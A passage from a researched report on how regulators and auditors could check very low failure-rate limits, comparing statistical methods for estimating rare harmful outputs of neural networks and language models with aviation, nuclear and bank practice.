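3. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, the tester replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, choosing λ to make the distribution as normal as possible, and tests again. If the scores still aren't normal, RoMA returns "Fail" and gives no estimate.
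4. The tester calculates how many standard deviations separate the average score from the score that would count as a failure, and reads the probability of failure off the normal curve.

In one example, 10,000 altered copies of an image had an average wrong-label score of 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. A score above 0.6 counted as a failure. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4 percent of altered copies should fail.

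The transformation in the third step is important because, without it, the scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13 percent of the 10,000 test images.

gRoMA repeats this process for many images in a category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far the average could be from the truth. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is too low by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).

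### A braking system with a limit of one in a billion

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic emergency braking system and a δ of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. They divide δ among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. If glare affects 1 percent of driving, the system is allowed to fail 100 times as often during glare as it would be if glare were constant. The illustration includes no test results, and they leave a full trial on a real system to future work.

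They count it as an advantage that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance. But a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. If developers simply counted failures, about 4.6 billion tests without a failure would be enough.

The published test of the second tool was far smaller. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) used 100 images per category and accepted an error of five percentage points, 50 million times the limit in the braking example. Even that margin depended on assuming that the scores for individual images stay within five standard deviations. Without that assumption, the scores could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the inequality guarantees only that the chance of overstating robustness by more than five points is below 61 percent.

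A certificate for a failure rate of one in a billion would depend almost entirely on the assumption that scores follow a normal curve. On that curve, an event this rare is six standard deviations above the average, while 10,000 samples usually include nothing beyond four. If the scores instead followed a Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same average and standard deviation, failures would occur about once in 38,000 cases. This distribution looks similar to the normal curve in the middle but has heavier tails, and a normality test on a few hundred samples would often miss the difference.

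The limit is also a rate per hour, whereas the tools estimate a rate per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If one misread image could cause a failure and errors were independent, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per image would mean a failure about every 9,300 hours. But real brakes would probably respond to several images in sequence, and errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together, so converting the per-image rate into an hourly one requires a model of the whole braking system.

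gRoMA also counts only images that the network classifies correctly before anyone alters them. In the published test, the network got about 6 percent of ordinary images wrong, yet its robustness scores ranged from 99.52 to 99.91 percent. A braking system could miss some pedestrians in perfect conditions without any effect on its certificate.

### The evidence for RoMA

Researchers have checked RoMA only at much higher failure rates. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared its estimates with exact failure counts on six small networks, whose true failure rates ranged from 11 to 95 percent. Every estimate was within one percentage point of the true rate, though the two largest errors both underestimated it. That is accurate for failure rates this high, but one percentage point is ten million times the braking limit.

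In the comparison, the exact count did not finish within 24 hours on any of the five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Levy and Perl cite ACAS Xu as an example of networks small enough for exact counting. RoMA gave estimates for all five in under 16 minutes each, but nobody knows how accurate they were.

Levy and colleagues also tested two versions of a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82 percent of sentences with one version and 75 percent with the other. With typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. RoMA's estimate for one version was still close to the exact failure rate (5.6 percent against 5.4 percent), but plain counting also works well when the failure rate is above 5 percent.

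Levy and Perl acknowledge that scores for typing errors are often not normally distributed, and that RoMA can't provide a valid certificate when they aren't. They suggest either narrowing the domain until the scores are normal and listing the excluded inputs as uncertified, or counting every case, which is possible only for small sets of inputs. Narrowing the domain is honest as long as the certificate states what it excludes. But the authority was supposed to fix the domain in advance, and a developer who can redraw it after seeing the results could exclude the inputs that cause trouble.

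They also concede that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. By design, the certificate does not cover attackers, because RoMA follows aviation in treating failures as random. That assumption makes sense for scratches on a lens, but for a chatbot it leaves out many of the people most likely to obtain dangerous answers.

RoMA is also hard to apply to chatbots. It needs a confidence score for every label, though not the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and a chatbot's users normally see only text. Free text also has no fixed set of wrong labels. An auditor would have to build a separate classifier to score how harmful each answer is, and that classifier's mistakes would affect the result.

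### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the queries most likely to draw a harmful answer. They call a query's chance of drawing one its elicitation probability. A few queries usually have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest and account for much of the risk.

The method measures the elicitation probability of each query in a test set and fits a line to the ten highest. The linear form comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. If S is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds p, the theory suggests log S is roughly a linear function of −log(−log p) when p is near the top of the range.

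For example, suppose the top 1 percent of queries have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 percent have probabilities above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

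Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 50, although 72 percent were within a factor of ten. Thirty-four percent were too low.

The researchers also tried fitting a normal curve to the scores of all the queries. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of 250 and were too low 72 percent of the time. The gap between the two methods was larger in forecasts of how often queries would exceed a high elicitation probability: the extreme-value forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven, and the normal-curve forecasts by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000.

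Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, to save computing time. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku generated full answers and counted any that included a key piece of information. In that test, forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, and they were right 75 percent of the time about whether it would exceed 50 percent.

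An auditor would still need a wide safety margin, because about a third of the main forecasts were too low. The forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million from a line fitted to ten points. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt.

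### Making rare outputs common

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the general problem of estimating a probability too low to measure by random sampling. They tested several approaches, including importance sampling, which makes the rare output more common in the sample and then corrects for the change. They applied it to the inputs by searching for strings of text that made a small model produce a chosen word, and giving each string less weight the more the search had favoured it.

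*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the same idea to whole answers. The researchers created an unsafe version of a model by changing its activations, the numbers it calculates internally on the way to an answer. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and had an AI judge identify the harmful ones. Each harmful answer then counted as:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

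The estimated harm rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 answers had come from the original model instead, probably none would have been harmful.

The researchers tried this on five openly available models. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But 10,000 samples can't confirm a rate far below one in 10,000, so the method's estimates of such low rates remain unchecked.

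A low estimate for one query is also weak evidence about slightly different ones. When asked a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer. Another AI model then reworded the question 25 times without trying to trick Llama, and the estimate for the worst rewording was 28 percent.

They combined these estimates with extreme value theory to predict the risk from new queries. They used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded queries to forecast the worst cases among the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were fairly accurate. However, they split the queries at random, so nearly every query in the larger group was closely related to one in the smaller group. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a new subject.

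If the tester fixes the unsafe version in advance, an importance sampling estimate is correct on average and can't be negative, so it can exceed 20 times the true rate at most one time in 20. If the judge is also accurate, a tester who gets an estimate of 20 in a million can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least one in a million. There is no similar limit on underestimates. If half of a model's harmful answers are of a kind that the unsafe version almost never gives, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and the tester won't be able to detect the error from the sample.

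### Extrapolating from a model's activations

Importance sampling has to find examples of the rare output, which may be impossible if only an obscure input triggers it. So Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which can give an estimate without any examples. They compare the problem to a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that looks random. Finding a text that produces a given string is practically impossible, but we can easily calculate the probability of that string by treating the output as random.

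The paper's main method records a model's activations just before it outputs a word, for tens of thousands of random inputs. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real activations would give more than four billion artificial ones. The estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the target word. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

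Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on models with one to four layers. They picked words that the models produced at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and measured the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by activation extrapolation. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to the gap between the chosen word's score and the highest score, was barely more accurate than giving every word the same estimate. This result casts doubt on RoMA, which also uses a normal curve to estimate the probability of rare events, although RoMA first checks that the observed scores look normal.

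Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates before comparing the methods, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often estimated zero probability for the rarest words, and an auditor who believed that estimate would pass the model. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest words.

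Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that divides one very unlikely event into several more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the chosen word, makes altered copies of them and repeats. It then multiplies the shares kept at each step to get the estimate. In preliminary tests, versions that assumed activations follow a normal distribution typically had about five times the error score of versions that assumed a distribution with heavier tails.

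The new method was less biased than activation extrapolation, the older method, but its errors varied more from word to word. Which did better overall depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. The older method tended to overestimate, which may be an advantage in an audit because it would fail some safe systems rather than pass unsafe ones.

These experiments are far from a test of a commercial chatbot. They used tiny models, random strings of text and single words, and some of the activations in the new method may not correspond to any possible input. Parulekar and Liu state that their method is not a way to certify safety. Even the probabilities they treat as true are uncertain at the bottom of the range, because a one-in-a-billion word would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

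### What an auditor could repeat

| Method | What the auditor needs | Most demanding check so far | Main way to miss a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoMA and gRoMA | Confidence scores for every label | Failure rate of about 5 percent | The tail is heavier than a normal curve |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Many answers to each query, or the model's output probabilities | About 1,000 times as many queries as in the test | New queries differ from the test queries |
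| Importance sampling of answers | The model's weights and a reliable judge | Harm rate of about one in 10,000 | The unsafe version rarely gives some kinds of harmful answer |
| Activation extrapolation | The model's activations | About one in a billion, in tiny models | The assumptions about activations are wrong |

Extreme-value forecasting is the easiest method for an outside auditor to repeat on a chatbot. The auditor could ask 1,000 queries 100 times each and grade the 100,000 answers. However, asking each query 100 times can't measure elicitation probabilities much below 1 percent, and the forecast needs at least a few queries above that level. Importance sampling and activation extrapolation require the developer to share the model or run the auditor's code on it.

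An auditor can check an extrapolation method by first using it to predict a rate that can be counted. With results from 100,000 queries, the auditor could make forecasts from random sets of 1,000 and compare them with the full results. If many forecasts are too low, the method is unsuitable for this model. If they are accurate, the auditor has some reason to trust a slightly longer extrapolation, but not one a million times longer.

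The auditor could also have the developer train a copy of the model to fail at a known rate of one in a million requests, then check whether the method's estimate is close to that rate. An estimate of zero would show that the method is unreliable for that kind of failure, but even if the estimate is accurate, the method could still miss a natural failure with a different cause. The auditor can also compare two methods, since a large disagreement means that at least one is wrong.

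Some errors will become obvious only after release. If a chatbot has a certified harm rate of one in a billion and gives a billion answers a day, five or more harmful answers should occur on only about 0.4 percent of days. If reviewers find that many on the first day, the certificate is almost certainly wrong. For the braking system, the time to the first failure depends on the number of cars. Suppose the true failure rate is 100 times the limit and each car drives for an hour a day. The first failure would come after about ten days on average with a million cars, but after about 27 years with 1,000.

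## How do aviation and nuclear regulators check targets too small to test?

Aviation and nuclear regulators set some limits so low that nobody could verify them by running the whole system and waiting for it to fail. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often those failures would combine into an accident, and regulators check the calculation. This works well for hardware that wears out, but much less well for design errors and human mistakes. For software, aviation regulators audit how the manufacturer developed it instead of asking for a failure probability.

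### One in a billion per flight-hour

US rules require that a catastrophic failure, which normally means multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". They also require that no single failure can cause one. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on the rule, defines "extremely improbable" as a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour or less. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same terms and values, and Levy and Perl used the same figure for their braking system.

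The 10⁻⁹ figure dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight-hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one severe accident from system failures per ten million flight-hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that allowance, or 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

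Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives another justification for the limit. It assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, but Rushby points out that manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. Suppose 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, a total of 375 million hours. If each aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about 37 catastrophic failures. The FAA warns that the values are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed to them have had an acceptable safety record.

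The FAA accepts a calculated probability of up to about three times the limit, because data on part failures are imprecise. But it does not accept the calculation alone. If experience shows that a failure can occur, a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough.

### Building the figure from parts

Engineers usually do the calculation with a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works down to the part failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities of two failures if either would be enough, and multiply them if both are necessary.

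Suppose an aircraft loses a critical function only if two identical computers both fail during a one-hour flight, and service records show that each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, one-tenth of the 10⁻⁹ limit.

Now suppose that 1 percent of computer failures have a cause that disables both at once, such as overheating in the compartment they share. Both computers then fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, common causes would have to account for fewer than about one in 11,000 failures. Nobody could confirm that from service records, because at one failure per 100,000 hours, 11,000 failures would take 1.1 billion hours of operation. The small probability calculated for a redundant system depends on assuming that its parts fail independently,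 and that assumption is as hard to test as the original limit.

The FAA therefore asks for engineering evidence of independence, such as physical separation and studies of what a fire or a burst tyre could damage. If the applicant cannot show that a set of failures are independent, the FAA also treats them as a single failure. In the example, the overheating would break the rule against single failures, whatever its probability.

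Hidden failures also need separate limits. If a backup can break without anyone noticing, the chance that it is already broken grows with the time between checks. In the FAA's worked example, one part fails four times per million hours and is checked only every 1,000 hours, so it has a 0.4 percent chance of being broken when the crew needs it. The probabilities of the example's seven combinations of failures add up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight-hour, which is within the limit. The design would still be unacceptable, partly because the FAA caps the probability of such hidden failures at 0.1 percent.

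An auditor also has to check the inputs. The FAA publishes probabilities for conditions such as crosswinds and cargo fires, which applicants may use without further justification. It lists two probabilities for flight conditions that require a stall warning: one in 100 flights and four in a million flights. An applicant who chose the lower figure could make the loss of the warning system look 2,500 times less dangerous without changing the aircraft.

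### Software gets a level instead of a probability

The 10⁻⁹ target excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Engineers instead work out how bad the effects of a software failure could be, and the worst effect determines the software's assurance level. A standard called DO-178C then sets objectives for each level. Rushby gives the number of objectives in the previous edition, DO-178B:

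| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight-hour for the failure condition | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |
| None | None | E | 0 |

The FAA's *AC 20-115D*, which recognises the current standard, explains that the standard consists of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that developers have met the objectives. A guide for FAA staff, the *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), lists 22 kinds of records, including requirements, source code, test results and problem reports. A reviewer can pick a requirement, find the code that implements it and check that a test covers it. At level A, the tests must also exercise the code's branches thoroughly, which helps reveal code that no requirement calls for.

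In the US, engineers employed by the manufacturers and approved by the FAA do much of this checking. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest. The counterargument is that these engineers know the systems better than outsiders could, and that the FAA could not otherwise provide enough reviewers.

Rushby also describes a puzzle in this system. The limit for a catastrophic failure is 100 times stricter than for a hazardous one, but level A has only one more objective than level B, along with more independent checking. All the objectives concern whether the software is correct, not how often it fails. An auditor can therefore confirm that a manufacturer met all 66 objectives but cannot convert that finding into a failure rate.

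### Why testing cannot show that software meets the limit

Verifying a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion failure-free hours of testing. That is some 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies of the software running at once. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, examined the possible shortcuts and found that none solved the problem (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993).

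One shortcut is to record how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate from the trend. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system, where increasing the testing time nearly 12-fold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They add that a repair can introduce a new and worse fault, so earlier test results may not apply to the repaired program.

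Another shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, any two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so redundancy, the main way to achieve very low failure rates in hardware, is much less reliable for software.

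A good development record does not make up for what testing cannot show either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92 percent. They also show that, without strong prior evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Strong prior beliefs would give a better answer, but someone would have to justify them.

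The argument is weaker for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission takes about 16 months for a program that handles one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second, but over a million years for a program that handles ten inputs a second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that merely following a standard can mean missing chances to reduce risk.

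Chatbots are an exception because their limits can apply to each answer rather than each hour. A service that gives a billion answers a day would produce enough in three days to check a limit of one in a billion, in principle, if the graders were accurate enough. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point about conventional software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper. Faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible, but the results depend on how trustworthy the simulation and the automated checks of its outputs are.

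### Does auditing the process work?

Regulators have openly acknowledged that they lack a figure for software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini find this position unsatisfactory because, in their view, regulators demand a very low failure probability, accept that nobody can prove it, and then certify the system by a method that is also insufficient.

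The safety record is better than this criticism might suggest. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. He credits the standard, but also thorough accident investigations, a small number of experienced companies, and aircraft designs that change in large steps only every 10 or 20 years. The effect of the audits is hard to separate from that of these other conditions, most of which don't hold for AI.

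One way to connect process evidence to a failure rate is to estimate the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. If the program has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect program fails at most once in 100,000 hours, the overall rate is at most one failure in 100 million hours. But by the formula for past successes, developers would need a record of nearly 1,000 flawless projects to justify the one in 1,000 figure. The approach also suits small programs with precise requirements much better than language models, which developers already know are imperfect.

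### How a wrong assumption passed through the 737 MAX analysis

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor caused a software function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS behaved as Boeing had specified, so checking the code against its requirements would not have revealed the problem.

The mistake was in the analysis of how severe a malfunction would be. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond correctly. Boeing had tested the nose-down movement in a simulator, but not the sensor failure that could cause it. That failure would also have set off several other alerts.

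The rules allow a "major" failure to occur as often as once in 100,000 flight-hours and to result from a single fault. If Boeing had classified the malfunction as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter and the rules would have prohibited relying on one sensor. The assumption about pilots therefore determined which limit applied before anyone calculated a probability.

A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had relied on pilots responding within about four seconds, even though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. An international panel of aviation regulators found that Boeing's documents had not presented MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to assess it independently. An auditor who saw only the final classification would have had no reason to question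 it.

After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The estimate made after the first crash was far more realistic than the original analysis, but revising an estimate this way can prevent further accidents only if the regulator acts on it in time.

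Congress later told the FAA to emphasise documenting how quickly pilots respond to failures. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify, with simulator or flight tests if necessary, that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If specialists judge the warning recognisable and the workload acceptable, manufacturers can assume in their analysis that the pilots will respond successfully.

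### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C assumes that engineers write detailed requirements and then write code to meet them. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, so tracing every line of code to a requirement would reveal little about what the network does.

EASA has been developing an alternative called learning assurance. Its March 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers would have to justify their choice of data, document the training, verify the trained model and provide numerical bounds on how it performs on new data. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025.

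If a system made no errors on a million independent test images, the test would bound its error rate at about three per million. That could be enough for a tool that helps a pilot look for a runway, if the pilot can easily notice a mistake, but it is thousands of times too weak for a system in which a single error could cause a crash.

### Nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of their risk of death from all other accidents, and the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many industries, the absolute figures for these goals are still based on US death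 rates from the 1980s.

Checking these goals directly would require forecasting the weather, the evacuation and the health effects of radiation. The NRC therefore uses a simpler subsidiary goal, that a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴). The forum post lists the same figure for Japan, and a figure ten times stricter for France, Finland, Canada and Russia.

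Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* describes a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ as a target that US operators must demonstrate they meet. But the NRC adopted it as a goal for its own decisions, not as a licence condition. A plant whose estimated frequency rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴ has not broken its licence for that reason alone. Licence conditions mostly concern things that inspectors can check directly, such as how long a plant may run with an emergency generator out of service. An AI regulator can likewise use an uncertain estimate to guide its decisions without having to prove in court that a company exceeded a threshold.

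The two sources also give different figures for the US goal for large releases of radiation, 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year in one and 10⁻⁵ in the other. The NRC proposed the lower figure for any large release and uses the higher one for those that happen before people nearby can evacuate, so a limit can differ tenfold depending on how the event is defined.

The estimates do affect regulation. When an operator asks to change its licence, NRC guidance classes an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year as very small. The NRC normally rejects increases above one in 100,000 per year. It also uses the estimated increase in risk to decide how seriously to treat a safety violation. These practices may be changing, because an executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations by November 2026.

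### How engineers estimate core damage

A probabilistic risk assessment begins with a list of events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power from the grid. For each one, an event tree sets out which safety systems would have to work and what happens if they don't. Fault trees give the probability that each system fails, based on data about its parts and estimates of human error. Analysts then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage.

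Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 30 years. It has two emergency generators, each with an independent 2 percent chance of failing, and a common cause disables both another 0.1 percent of the time. The chance of losing both is 0.02² + 0.001, or 0.14 percent. If workers then have a 10 percent chance of failing to restore power in time, this sequence damages the core about five times in a million years. That is about 5 percent of the NRC's goal, and a full assessment includes thousands of other sequences.

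An auditor can check much of this, because the grid failures and generator tests are in the plant's records. The common-cause figure is harder to verify and accounts for about 70 percent of the result. The one-in-ten figure is a judgment about how people would behave in an emergency the plant has probably never had. Nuclear analysts estimate such probabilities, but the FAA considers it infeasible to do so for pilots.

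Engineers from outside the plant's team review the assessment against an industry standard and record where it falls short. The NRC can then focus on the weaknesses that matter for a particular decision. It also maintains its own risk model of every US plant, so it can compare its estimate with the operator's. But both models may draw on the same industry data and leave out the same kinds of accident.

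Software causes the same difficulty in nuclear power as in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed no more than one failure in a billion demands. About 20 years earlier, the limit for the Sizewell B plant had been one in ten million. They saw no matching improvement in anyone's ability to show that a system meets such a limit.

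### How accurate were the estimates?

The first full assessment was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. It analysed two US plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about once in 3,000. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It criticised the data and the treatment of common causes and human behaviour, and it considered the summary a poor description of the report. But it also praised the method and recommended that the NRC use it more widely.

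In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant, operators misread the situation and much of the core melted. The study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, so its analysis of how accidents happen was useful even though its overall estimate was unreliable.

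The historical record is only a weak test of such totals. The world's power reactors have had three widely recognised core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about one per 6,700 reactor-years, with a 95 percent interval from about one per 2,300 to one per 32,000. If every reactor exactly met the US goal of one per 10,000, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of three or more accidents. At the 1975 estimate of one per 20,000, the chance would be 8 percent.

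The rate also depends on how meltdowns are counted. Counting the three Fukushima meltdowns separately gives one per 4,000 reactor-years. Including earlier partial meltdowns, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, gives a higher rate. And reactors differ so much that an average over all of them is a poor guide to the risk at any one plant. Three Mile Island is the only core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years at large US plants, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 900 and one in 200,000 per reactor-year. To show with 95 percent confidence that US plants meet the goal, the current fleet would have to run for more than 300 years without core damage.

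The three meltdowns at Fukushima do not count as independent events, because a tsunami flooded the site and disabled emergency power for several reactors at once. An analyst who assumed that the generators failed independently would have calculated a tiny probability for this, much like the one for the two aircraft computers.

### What makes parts of these estimates checkable

Regulators can check the inputs to these calculations far better than the totals, mainly because individual parts fail often enough to count. If 100 plants each test two emergency generators every month, they produce 2,400 results a year, and a 2 percent failure rate would mean about 48 failures. AI companies could collect similar data on some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. But two filters trained on similar examples may miss the same attacks, so an auditor could not simply multiply their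 failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

The data also stay relevant because designs change slowly. A valve installed ten years ago is usually the same valve today, and a new aircraft reuses many parts and methods from older ones. When a manufacturer changes something, the FAA expects it to assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months would have to show each time that the old failure rates still apply.

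Mandatory reporting lets regulators correct estimates before an accident happens. US nuclear operators must report significant events to the NRC, usually in writing within 60 days, and NRC analysts calculate how close each one came to core damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC estimated that the plant's problems had about a six in 1,000 chance of causing core damage within a year, or 60 times the annual goal. Near misses are much more common than meltdowns, so they provide a better check on the models, although analysts still need a model to interpret them.

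Inspectors can also compare the analysis with the actual plant or aircraft. The NRC stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants full time, where they can see whether a backup pump works and whether staff follow the procedures the analysis assumes. The FAA relies more on engineers employed by the manufacturer. These engineers have detailed knowledge, but the 737 MAX reviews found that important information about MCAS did not reach the FAA staff who needed it.

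## How do bank and vehicle regulators check targets against outcomes?

Bank regulators compare a bank's loss forecasts with its actual results every trading day, and they raise its capital requirement if losses exceed the forecast too often. Vehicle regulators can count crashes, but deaths are so rare that most comparisons between automated and human drivers use injuries instead. Much of this would also work for limits on common harmful AI outputs, as long as someone can find them.

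### Value at risk and the 250-day test

Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that a bank expects to exceed on a small share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 percent level is $50 million, it should lose more than that on 1 percent of trading days, or two or three days a year. The standard way to check this comes from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The committee writes international standards that national bank regulators put into law.

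Under the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares each day's value at risk (VaR) with its actual profit or loss and with what it would have made or lost by keeping the previous evening's positions all day. A loss larger than VaR is an exception. The bank counts exceptions for each result over the past 250 trading days, and the higher count applies. The second result is needed because the model forecasts losses on a fixed portfolio, so lucky trades during the day could hide a bad forecast. Both results exclude fees because they could also hide a bad forecast.

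If the bank can't calculate its VaR or its result for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank can't lower its exception count by leaving out data.

Zero to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (often called yellow), and ten or more in the red zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each count for models of different quality, assuming that days are independent. These probabilities determine how often each model would land in each zone:

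| Share of days on which losses really exceed VaR | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
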